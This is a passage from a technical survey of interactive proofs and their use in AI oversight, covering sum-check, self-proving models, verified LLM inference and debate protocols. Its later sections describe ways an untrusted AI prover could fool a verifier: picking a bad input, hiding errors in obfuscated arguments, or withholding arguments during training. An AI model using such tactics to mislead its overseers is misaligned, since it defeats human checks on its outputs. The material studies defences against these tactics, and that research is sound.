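For a polynomial g with 30 variables and degree at most 3 in each, the sum has about a billion terms. The prover sends 30 polynomials of four coefficients each, or 120 field elements. Over a field of about 2^128 elements, the soundness error is at most 90/2^128, which is below 10^-36. Until the last step, the verifier only needs to know a bound on the degree of g in each variable. The prover does much more work, since it has to evaluate g at a few billion points.

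In its last step, the verifier needs the value of g at a random point. The protocol is only useful if the verifier can get that value with little work, and how it does so depends on where g comes from.

### From logical formulas to polynomials

A logical formula combines variables that are true (1) or false (0) by "and", "or" and "not". To turn it into a polynomial, we replace each operation by arithmetic that gives the same result on 0 and 1:

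| Formula | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| not y | 1 − y |
| y and z | yz |
| y or z | y + z − yz |

The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃", for example, becomes (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃). The sum of this polynomial over all 0/1 settings is 3, the number of settings that make the formula true. A prover can therefore use the sum-check protocol to convince a verifier of how many solutions a formula has, even when it has none. Nobody knows of short certificates that prove a formula has no solutions in general.

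Here the verifier computes the last value itself by substituting the random field elements into the formula. At the point (2, 3, 5), the example gives (2 + 3 − 6)(1 − 5) = 4. This number has no logical meaning, but computing it takes at most one step per operation in the formula. If the variables occur S times in total, the polynomial's degrees in its variables add up to at most S, so the soundness error is at most S/|F|. For n variables, the field must have more than 2^n elements, or the count might wrap around. With 100 variables that occur 300 times, the error is below 10^-27.

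### The reach of interactive proofs

The class **IP** contains all problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every "yes" answer, with an error probability of at most 1/3. It includes problems without known short certificates. For example, a written proof that two graphs are not the same graph with its vertices renumbered might have to rule out every renumbering, and n vertices have n! of them. Gozon and Tian describe a much shorter conversation. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its vertices, shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, the prover can always tell, but if they are the same, it can only guess and is wrong half the time.

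Adi Shamir built on the sum-check protocol to prove that **IP = PSPACE**. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, even if it takes exponential time. It contains NP, and also problems such as deciding which player can force a win in a game with a polynomial number of moves.

Every problem in IP is in PSPACE, because a computer can work through all possible conversations one at a time, reusing its memory. This gives the prover's best strategy and the probability that it makes the verifier accept.

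The harder direction starts from formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. "For every x" becomes the product of the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" combines the two values by the rule for "or". Each step can double the degree in the other variables, so after 100 steps the degree could reach 2^100, and the prover's messages would be far too long. Alexander Shen's version of the proof adds rounds that replace every power x², x³ and so on by x, which keeps the degree low without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1.

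The theorem applies to computations that the verifier can write out in full. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the theorem fails when the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. A later section discusses what this means for human judgement.

### A prover that runs in polynomial time

The honest prover in these protocols needs an unrealistic amount of time. In earlier versions, it had to do more than polynomial work even for problems that a computer can solve quickly. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted a protocol for delegating ordinary computations, and first published theirs in 2008. In one of their examples, volunteers search ranges of numbers for Mersenne primes. A volunteer may falsely report that a range contains none, and the organisers gain nothing if checking the report takes as long as the search. A proof system is **doubly efficient** if its honest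 prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier does far less work than the computation takes.

Their protocol applies to a computation written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers, where each gate takes its two inputs from the layer before it. The values in each layer form a table, which has a low-degree extension. Goldwasser and colleagues make the prover justify every value it gives for one layer by a claim about the layer before it, from the output back to the input. The prover does not commit to the tables, as it would in PCP-based methods, so the main protocol needs no low-degree test.

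A circuit with four inputs illustrates the steps. It works over the integers modulo 101, adding the first two inputs, adding the last two, and multiplying the two sums. With the inputs 2, 3, 0 and 4, the sums are 5 and 4 and the output is 20.

1. The prover claims the output 20 and gives the values 5 and 4 for the two sums. The verifier checks that 5 · 4 = 20.
2. The verifier now has two values to check and combines them into one. The sums have the extension 5 − X, which is 5 at 0 and 4 at 1. The verifier draws a random point, say 10, and keeps the single claim that this extension is 5 − 10 = −5 there.
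3. The inputs have the extension 2 − 2x + y + 3xy. Each sum adds the inputs at y = 0 and y = 1, so the claim is that this polynomial, at x = 10, adds up to −5 over these two values of y. The prover sends its polynomial for this sum, 31Y − 18, and the verifier checks that −18 + 13 = −5.
4. The verifier draws another random point, say 2, where the prover's polynomial is 44. It computes the extension of the inputs at x = 10 and y = 2 directly, and gets 2 − 20 + 2 + 60 = 44.

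In a larger circuit, each value of a layer's extension is a weighted sum over all gates in the layer and all pairs of gates in the layer before it. A factor that is 1 for pairs that feed the gate and 0 for all others removes the irrelevant terms. The parties run the sum-check protocol on this sum. At its end, the verifier needs one value of the summed polynomial at a random point, and it puts this value together from two kinds of information:

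- **Values of the previous layer.** The verifier needs the extension of that layer at two points and asks the prover for both. The prover also sends the extension's polynomial along the line through these points, and the verifier picks a random point on the line. The claim about this one point is the starting point for the next layer.
- **The wiring.** The verifier needs the extension of the factor that records which gates are connected. For circuits with a sufficiently regular description, it computes this value itself without reading the circuit. For a broader class it asks the prover, who then proves the answer with the same protocol applied to a simpler computation.

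When the claims reach the input layer, the verifier computes the last value from the input, in time roughly proportional to the input's length. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the following bounds for an input of length n and a circuit with S gates in d layers, where a computer with memory on the order of log S can generate the circuit.

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Prover's time | polynomial in S |
| Verifier's time | n times a polynomial in d and log S |
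| Verifier's memory | on the order of log S |
| Communication | d times a power of log S |

The protocol always accepts a correct result from an honest prover. It accepts a wrong result with probability at most 1/2, even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol lowers this bound.

Suppose a circuit has one output and a billion gates, arranged in 100 layers of ten million. A 24-bit number identifies a gate within its layer. In a common variant that uses one variable for each bit, the sum-check for a layer has 48 rounds of three field elements each, and the polynomial along the line adds 25 more. The prover therefore sends about 17,000 field elements for the whole circuit. Over a field of 2^128 elements, the soundness error is below 10^-34.

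The savings depend on the number of layers, because the verifier works through them one by one. The savings are largest for computations that split into many parallel parts. If a computation has a billion steps and each needs the result of the one before, the circuit has about a billion layers, and checking it this way takes at least as long as running it.

A circuit without a regular description poses another problem, because reading it takes as long as evaluating it. The verifier can do this work before it knows the input, because the points at which it will need the wiring depend only on its own coin tosses. It can draw these points, compute the values and store them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the verifier can use the stored values only once, even if the next input is different. The first run reveals the random points, and a prover that knows them can prepare false polynomials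 that agree with the correct ones at those points.

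## Checking trained models on tasks with a formal definition

In every protocol so far, the honest prover follows a program that its designers wrote, but a trained model has no such program. It may answer a question correctly and still fail to answer the verifier's follow-up queries, so it must learn to give proofs as well as answers.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a function that defines the right answer to each input, and a hand-written verifier for this function with a proven soundness error s. The model receives an input, returns an answer and then replies to the verifier's queries. Its **verifiability** is the probability that the verifier accepts when the input comes from a given distribution. If this is at least β, the model is **β-self-proving**.

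Soundness holds for every input and every model, so a wrong answer passes with probability at most s even if someone trained the model to deceive the verifier. Verifiability is an average over one distribution of inputs, so a model that proves 95% of its answers on four-digit numbers may prove none on eight-digit numbers. The user would get fewer usable answers, but a wrong one would be no more likely to pass. A β-self-proving model is also right on at least a fraction β − s of inputs, since the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s.

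Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two integers a and b. To prove that the answer is y, a prover can supply two integers u and v. The verifier checks that y is positive, that it divides both a and b, and that ua + vb = y. Every common divisor of a and b also divides ua + vb, so none can be larger than y. For 84 and 60, u = 3 and v = −4 prove that the answer is 12, because 252 − 240 = 12. The wrong answer 6 also divides both numbers, but it has no proof, because 84u + 60v is always a multiple of 12. This verifier needs no randomness and has soundness error 0.

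They trained a small transformer, with 6.7 million parameters, on integers up to 10,000.

| Training data | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

The first model makes the fewest mistakes, but its user cannot tell which 0.2% of answers are wrong. The third model is wrong on 1.4% of inputs, and the verifier rejects all of these answers. The verifier also rejects correct answers on another 1.9% of inputs because the model's proof fails. The user loses 3.3% of the answers but can rely on the rest.

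### Two ways to train a self-proving model

The models in the last two rows learned by **transcript learning**. They were trained on complete conversations that the verifier accepted, and each training step makes the model's side of a conversation more likely. Amit and colleagues prove that these steps increase, on average, the probability that the model reproduces the given conversation. This probability is a lower bound on verifiability, because a model may also convince the verifier with a different proof. For example, 8 and −11 are as valid a proof of the answer 12 as 3 and −4.

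If the task has a doubly efficient proof system, the system's honest prover can generate the conversations. For some other tasks, it is easier to start from the proof and construct the problem from it. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is generally hard, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime.

The second method, **reinforcement learning from verifier feedback**, needs no example conversations. The model produces its own answer and replies, and the training program runs the verifier and updates the model's parameters only if the verifier accepts. On average, these updates directly increase verifiability. However, a model whose proofs always fail never receives an update, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning. Their proof that transcript learning converges to a self-proving model relies on simplifying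 assumptions, such as concavity, that may not hold for real networks.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. The soundness guarantee applies only if the reward program can also check answers to new questions. A program that compares answers with stored solutions is enough for training, but it cannot check an answer to a question that nobody has solved.

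### When the verifier is trained too

Some tasks, such as checking whether a program matches an English description, have a right answer but no hand-written verifier. Prover-verifier training, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains one network as the prover and another as the verifier. It rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting its claim accepted, whether or not the claim is true.

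Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extend this to conversations of several rounds. They prove that the prover's and verifier's strategies form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the losses depend on the worst input. Training uses a limited number of inputs and provers, so it cannot establish that the networks have reached this equilibrium. An input or a prover that never came up in training may still fool the verifier.

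In one experiment, networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten vertices are the same up to renumbering. Verifiers learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly by questioning a prover, and the prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone.

The other experiment used two language models from 2024, GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The verifier had to distinguish correct Python programs from copies with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The two best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from the training method, because a modified method also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

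Hammond and Adam-Day also ran ten conversations for each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Verifiers in most protocols misjudged fewer programs every time than the verifier working alone, but this result covers only the provers they had trained. They warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety and point out that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

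### Scoring a model on questions it may have seen

Users who cannot verify individual answers usually measure a model's accuracy on a test set. This is reliable if the test questions played no part in training, which is hard to ensure for models trained on much of the internet. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what an evaluator can learn without this assumption. The developer and the evaluator share a labelled sample from a distribution D, and the model may depend on the sample in any way. The evaluator sees only the model's outputs on the sample and must estimate the model's error rate on D.

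For many distributions this is impossible. Suppose two models answer every test question correctly, but on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator receives the same outputs from both, so it gives both the same estimate. Their true error rates differ by the probability that a new input lies outside the test set, so for at least one model the estimate is off by at least half this probability. If D is uniform over 100-bit strings, a billion test cases cover less than one input in 10^20, and the estimate for at least one model is off by almost 50 percentage points or more.

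Evaluation is possible if a small number of inputs make up most of D. Talwar calls a distribution **amenable** if some set of k inputs covers all but a fraction γ of it, where γ approaches 0 as k grows. The evaluator splits the sample in two and computes the error rate on the second part, where every input that does not also occur in the first part counts as an error. An input that occurs only once in the sample therefore never counts as correct, because the model may have memorised it.

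This requires a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 inputs cover all but a fraction γ of a yes-or-no task. With about 790,000 labelled examples, Talwar's bound puts the estimate within 15 percentage points plus γ of the true error rate, with 98% confidence. About 100 fresh examples would be enough to estimate the error rate to within 15 points. Part of this difference in sample size is unavoidable, because a model chosen with access to the sample can make its mistakes on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in D.

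Many real distributions are at least partly amenable. Talwar cites a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion words in total and 3.46 million distinct words. The 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of the total, so a moderate number of words may be enough to evaluate a program that reads English aloud. The evaluator does not have to know in advance whether D is amenable, because another of Talwar's algorithms estimates this from the sample. It returns upper and lower bounds on the score that are valid for every distribution but far apart when D is spread out.

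### How self-correction exposes memorised answers

When D is not amenable, the evaluator can still learn more by querying the model at new inputs, even without knowing their correct answers. Talwar uses self-correctors for this.

Suppose the right answers come from a linear function on 100-bit strings. A developer has 2,000 labelled test strings and builds a model that gives the right answers on them and follows a different linear function everywhere else. The model scores 100% on the test set but is right on only half of all inputs. A linearity test would not reveal this, since the model is almost exactly linear.

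The evaluator can expose this model by applying the two-query correction to its answers on the test strings. For each test string x, the correction queries the model at two random strings, which are almost never in the test set, so the result is the wrong linear function's value at x. For most wrong functions, this value differs from the label on about half of the test strings. Even if the developer searches all 2^100 linear functions for the one that fits the labels best, that function will almost certainly differ from more than a third of the labels.

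The general method bounds the model's true error rate from above by the sum of two measured rates, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The first is the corrected function's error rate on the labelled sample. Because the corrected function belongs to a limited class, this rate is close to its error rate on D when there are enough labels. The second is how often the model differs from the corrected function on fresh unlabelled inputs. If the model is close to the class, the bound is also close to the true rate.

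Talwar's main example is the class of linear functions on d bits, where the bits are independent and each is 1 with probability between 10% and 90%. It uses Kopparty and Saraf's corrector for such inputs. To reach accuracy α, the evaluator needs on the order of d/α² labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones, up to logarithmic factors. A similar result holds for functions that depend on only a few of their input bits.

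Extra queries cannot fully replace the labels. With too few labels, several linear functions fit them equally well, and the evaluator cannot tell from the answers whether the model follows the right one. With enough correct labels, the evaluator could learn the function by solving linear equations. If a small fraction of the labels are wrong, researchers believe learning the function is computationally hard, but evaluating a model remains efficient.

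### Evaluation with the owner's help

A model's owner can do much of the evaluation work even if the evaluator does not trust the owner. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple protocol in which the owner reports the model's result on every input in a fresh sample. The evaluator checks that the average of these results matches the owner's claim, then recomputes a few results chosen at random.

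Suppose the owner claims 90% accuracy, and the evaluator wants to reject the claim if it is off by 3 percentage points or more. On about 26,500 fresh inputs, the model's true average is within 1 point of its overall accuracy with 99% confidence. The evaluator accepts only if the average the owner reports for these inputs is within 1 point of the claim. To get a claim that far off accepted, the owner must therefore misreport at least 1% of the results, and an evaluator who checks 459 results at random will find at least one of these with 99% probability. Without the owner's help, the evaluator would have to run and score the model on about 12,000 inputs.

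In general, to detect an error of size g, the evaluator runs the model on the order of 1/g times instead of 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that the evaluator still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs, unless the true accuracy is close to 0 or 1. If a program generates the inputs from random seeds, the evaluator can generate only the ones it checks, but the result describes the model's performance on artificial data. The protocol can also allow for small disagreements between the two parties' scores, such as those that arise when people judge the outputs.

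### Searching for self-reductions automatically

Self-correctors rely on random self-reductions, which experts found by hand for four decades. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) presents Bitween, a program that searches for them. Bitween runs a given program at related random points, such as r, x + r and x − r, and multiplies the outputs in various combinations. It then uses linear regression to find an equation that connects these products. Finally, it removes the terms with small coefficients, rounds the other coefficients to simple fractions and tries to verify the equation formally.

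One result is the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^-x), which many neural networks use to turn any number into one between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = σ(x + r) · (σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

For x = ln 3 and r = ln 2, a correct program returns σ(x + r) = 6/7 and σ(r) = 2/3. The numerator is then −2/7 and the denominator is −8/21, so the fraction equals 3/4, the correct value of σ(ln 3). Bitween found the equation from 15 random samples.

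On a benchmark of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions, Bitween found self-reductions for 43 using a fixed list of query points. A second version, in which a language model proposes new kinds of query points, found them for 64.

Such equations can correct a faulty program for the sigmoid function, but not a trained network that contains that function, because the network computes a different function, which may have no useful self-reduction. Rounding also limits the correction. When r and x + r are both large, the fraction's numerator and denominator are close to zero, so a small error in either answer can greatly change the result.

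### Proving which computation a language model ran

A company that hosts a language model could secretly run a smaller one or cut its answers short. The Sable system (Solberg, 2026) lets the company prove that a particular model produced a given text. Sable fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) in advance with a public commitment based on Merkle trees.

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which suits the sum-check protocol. If C = AB, a value of C's extension at a random point (u, v) is a sum:

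C(u, v) = sum over all k of A(u, k) · B(k, v).

The sum-check reduces a claim about this sum to one value of A's extension and one of B's. If B contains weights, the prover opens the commitment to prove B's value. A comes from an earlier step of the computation, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof works back this way from the output text to the prompt. Steps that are not sums and products, such as exponentials, use public tables, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a table.

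The proof must concern exact numbers. Ordinary language models use floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result, so Sable proves the computation of an integer version of the model. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, and an equation could hold modulo this prime without holding for the integers. The system therefore also has to guarantee that no relevant quantity grows large enough to wrap around.

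Solberg measured these costs for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters in 64 layers.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Proving 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| Proving 16,384 tokens on one GPU | 398 seconds |
| Size of the proof for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking the proof for 4,096 tokens on one CPU core | 19 seconds |

Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so the run itself takes about two seconds for 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes longer than that, but it needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights. The soundness error is 2^-103 in an idealised model of the hash function. A cheating prover can make many attempts, and its chance of success grows in proportion to the number of hashes it computes, but after 2^60 hashes that chance is still at most about 2^-43.

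An accepted proof establishes that the committed weights produced exactly this text from this prompt, with the agreed sampling and stopping rules. It doesn't establish that the text is true, because the company can also prove honestly that the model gave a wrong answer. The verifier for greatest common divisors, by contrast, accepts a correct answer from any model and does not check how the model found it.

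The proof also concerns the integer version rather than the published model. On a standard text collection, the most likely next token is the same for both versions at 86.3% of positions. For two other models, Solberg found that the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two common benchmarks.

Each Sable proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct them all, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Solberg compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden and has shorter proofs, of about 18.8 MB. FlashProve works on a model that has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them per token. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a window of text, whereas a Sable proof covers the whole reply.

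### A copied function with one bad input

A guarantee about most inputs is not enough if a mistake on one particular input would be disastrous. This matters in distillation, which trains a fast program f to imitate a slow but trusted function g. The following game models the case where an untrusted AI supplies f.

1. A referee picks g from a known class of functions that turn n-bit strings into single bits. Each function in the class has a description of n² bits and is easy to evaluate. The referee also draws a random input x*. The AI knows g and x*, but the verifier knows neither.
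2. The AI hands over a function f from the same class.
3. The verifier queries g at n³ random inputs, inspects f and questions the AI.
4. The verifier then loses access to g. For each new input, it asks the AI for a short proof and either uses f or flags the input as unsafe.

The verifier must flag x* if f is wrong there. If f equals g and the AI is honest, the verifier may flag at most 1% of inputs. For large n, the verifier can meet both requirements with probability above 98%, even if the AI has unlimited computing power.

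Let B be the set of functions in the class that agree with g on all n³ queried inputs. A function in the class that differs from g on at least a fraction 1/n of inputs is in B with probability at most about e^(−n²). The class has at most 2^(n²) functions, so with overwhelming probability every function in B differs from g on less than a fraction 1/n of inputs.

The verifier does not know which member of B is g, but at most inputs this doesn't matter. Averaged over all inputs, less than 1/n of B gives the wrong answer. So more than 1% of B can be wrong at only a small fraction of inputs, less than 100/n, which is below 1% once n reaches 10,000. Since x* is random, at least 99% of B is almost certainly right at x*.

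The AI first proves how many functions B contains, which it can do because IP = PSPACE. For each new input x, it must then prove that at least 99% of B agrees with f(x), and the verifier flags x if the proof fails. If f is wrong at x*, at most 1% of B agrees with f(x*), so the AI would have to convince the verifier that this set is about 99 times larger than it is.

A protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser lets the verifier distinguish a large set from a much smaller one. The verifier picks a random hash function with about twice as many possible values as the large set has members, then asks the AI for a member with a randomly chosen hash value. The large set contains such a member at least 37% of the time, and the small set only about 0.5% of the time. The verifier can check that the AI's reply belongs to the set, and can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test a few times.

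The method is far from practical, because the AI may have to count an extremely large number of functions and the verifier needs the AI's help for every new input.

It also fails if the AI can choose x*. Suppose the class contains the function that is always 0 and every function that is 1 at exactly one input. Let g be 1 only at a secret input. The AI chooses this input as x* and gives the verifier the function that is always 0 as f. The verifier's queries to g almost certainly all return 0, and nearly all of B agrees with f at x*, so the verifier does not flag it.

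No other strategy would do better with this class. The AI can behave exactly as an honest AI would if g were always 0, when the verifier is allowed to flag only 1% of inputs. Unless the verifier queries the secret input, it cannot tell whether g is always 0, so it misses nearly every choice of x*. When x* is random, the same class causes no trouble, because x* is the secret input with probability only 1/2^n.

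Some classes are safe even against a chosen input. If g is linear, slightly more than n random queries almost certainly determine it, in which case B contains only g and the verifier can compute the right answer at any input without the AI.

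## When correctness depends on human judgement

A verifier can check a greatest common divisor because a short formula defines the right answer. For much of what people ask of AI systems, only a person can say whether an answer is good. Proposals to oversee such systems keep the roles of an interactive proof. The AI is the prover, a person or a weaker model is the verifier, and human judgement is an oracle. Each query is a question to a person, whose time is expensive, so the verifier should make as few queries as possible.

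Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be correct, and correctness depends on how people would read it. Experts could check one whole contract, but training a model takes feedback on many drafts, and having experts read them all would cost far too much.

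In this model, written instructions such as "check every clause for conflicts" take the place of a program, and an oracle can be consulted for a human judgement at any step. The AI predicts what a person would say, while the verifier asks a person, so only the verifier's queries take human time.

### Why the algebraic protocols fail

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier computing a polynomial at a random field point. Suppose the computation includes a human judgement H, which gives 0 or 1 for each question written in bits. Nobody can say what a person would answer to a question whose first bit is 5. The low-degree extension of H does have a value there, but that value depends on the answers to all possible questions. For questions of two bits, the extension at (5, 3) is

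8 · H(00) − 12 · H(01) − 10 · H(10) + 15 · H(11).

A 100-bit question is only about a dozen letters of text, but a sum over all such questions has 2^100 terms. The verifier cannot ask that many questions, and it cannot check the sum's value if the prover supplies it.

No other protocol with a single prover can solve this problem in general. Suppose a prover claims that a contract holds up in all 2^100 combinations of certain circumstances, and a person can judge any one combination. A computer could check them one at a time with little memory, so the claim belongs to PSPACE if computations may query the oracle. Now suppose the contract fails in exactly one combination. A dishonest prover can behave as an honest one would if the contract never failed. A verifier that asks about a million combinations then finds the failure with probability below 10^-24. Since the verifier has to accept when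 the claim is true, it will almost always accept here too.

IP = PSPACE therefore fails for some oracles. Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that it also fails, with probability 1, for an oracle whose answers are random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem also fails when computations may consult a black box. The theorem's proof starts from a circuit, and nobody can write human judgement as one.

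A theorem **relativises** if it holds unchanged when all parties have access to an arbitrary oracle. Irving proposes as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be useful for AI safety. He calls this only a heuristic, partly because he has no exact definition of a non-relativising result. Someone may find an application that breaks the rule, and he would welcome one because non-relativising methods are often stronger. The rule also doesn't apply where a formal verifier exists, as with self-proving models. A result that relativises may still be of no use, because giving everyone the same oracle accounts for the limits of human intuition but not for the limits of the machine's intuition.

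### Two competing provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems **debate** a question before a human judge. In the contract example, a second prover earns a reward for finding a combination in which the contract fails. It names one, and the verifier asks a person about that combination alone. If the contract holds in every combination, the objection fails. The verifier therefore needs only one human judgement to settle a claim about 2^100 combinations.

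For any oracle, two competing provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to exactly the problems in PSPACE with that oracle. The proof again uses formulas of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ …", but the condition at the end may now include oracle queries, so the formulas can express all of these problems.

The prover who says the formula is true chooses the x's and the opponent chooses the y's, in the order they appear. The verifier then checks the condition for these choices, querying the oracle where necessary. The first prover has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and the opponent has one if it is false. Debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs cannot. Neither part of the proof depends on how the oracle works.

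However, finding a winning choice may require searching exponentially many continuations. The proof allows both provers unlimited computing power, which real models do not have.

### Pointing to one faulty step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a debate that an honest prover can win with a realistic amount of work. Their main protocol has three steps.

1. The prover writes out every step of the computation, including its prediction of each human judgement.
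2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier steps on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only these steps and checks the disputed one, asking a person if it is a judgement.

Suppose the prover is told to examine a contract's 2,000 clauses, count the unclear ones, and approve the contract if there are none. If the prover marks an unclear clause as clear, the opponent points to that judgement and a person reads the clause. If the prover judges every clause correctly but miscounts the unclear ones, the opponent points to the faulty addition, which the verifier can check without asking anyone.

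To find an error, the opponent runs the computation itself and looks for the first line where its result differs from the prover's. All earlier lines are right, so that line in the prover's version does not follow from them. If the prover has made no errors, every objection fails.

Random spot checks would rarely find a single wrong line. PCPs get around this with encodings that need the computation in algebraic form, but the opponent makes these encodings unnecessary.

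For a computation of T steps, each honest prover needs time on the order of T log T, which is little more than the computation itself takes. The verifier needs the same number of human judgements for any T, and its own running time grows only with log T and the length of a query. An honest prover wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this **doubly-efficient debate**. It also works when the prover has to find the solution itself, if it can write an argument for the solution that people could check in full.

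The protocol uses **cross-examination**, in which the parties may question copies of each prover that cannot communicate with one another. With language models, a developer can get a fresh copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's input. Like the separated provers of an earlier section, the copies have to give consistent answers without knowing what the others were asked. In a version without copies, the prover states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation, the opponent says which half contains an error, and they continue with that half. A computation of a billion steps takes 30 rounds, but the verifier has to read a full description of the memory in each round.

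*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts every bit that the verifier reads. If the computation is a circuit with s gates, the prover writes down the value of each gate and the opponent names a faulty one. The verifier reads log₂ s bits to learn which gate it is, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs, which makes 33 bits for a billion gates. In general, the problems that a verifier can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a short piece of advice for each input length. A verifier that reads k bits has fewer than 2^k positions it could ever look at, so the verifier must read at least about log₂ n bits if the answer depends on the whole input. These results again assume provers with unlimited computing power.

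### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also analyse an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning that excludes any with clear methodological flaws. The prover excludes one study and claims that a person would find a flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks many people, and the prover wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

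Tiny errors in thousands of stated probabilities could add up to a wrong result, so the number of judgements the verifier needs depends on how sensitive the computation is to such errors. A number K measures this sensitivity. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The verifier needs on the order of K² judgements, regardless of the computation's length. K can be as large as the number of steps T, and the protocol saves no judgements once K reaches about √T. The constants are also large, so even for K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step.

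Asking more people averages out random disagreements but not shared biases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

### The need for an able opponent

If the opponent overlooks the faulty step or chooses not to point it out, the verifier accepts a false result. The theorems show that an honest strategy wins more than half the time against any opponent, which creates an incentive for honesty during training, but they do not show that training will find this strategy.

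*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. One requirement is that the models do not withhold good arguments during training to keep those arguments from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to guarantee this. They also describe the experimental evidence as mixed. Debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

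Doubly-efficient debate also requires the prover to write out an argument that people could check line by line. For a large software change, that would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works. In **recursive debate**, the prover instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the prover splits that one again. They continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge, so the prover only has to write out one branch of the argument.

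### Obfuscated arguments

In recursive debate, a prover can hide an error where neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this **obfuscated arguments problem** in 2020, after it came up in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose a prover claims that 8,633 is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to 92 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent has to pick the interval that contains the factor 89, which is easy for such a small number. But if the number is the product of two 300-digit primes, no known method can find a factor in a reasonable time. Both sides can quickly test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ten subclaims is false, but not which one. An opponent who guesses one of ten intervals in each of 300 rounds is right every time with probability 1 in 10^300.

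Changing who wins in such cases doesn't help. If the prover wins whenever the opponent fails to find an error, the verifier accepts false claims. If the opponent can win by saying there must be an error somewhere, the verifier rejects true claims as well as false ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opponent with an **estimator**, which only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true and does not have to find the error.

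1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for that answer. The higher the probability, the more the prover earns on average.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits this subclaim, and the estimator gives probabilities for its parts. If they imply that the earlier estimate was off in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it was off in the other direction, the prover loses in the same way.
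5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until a person can judge the remaining claim. The verifier then compares the estimator's last probability with the person's judgement.

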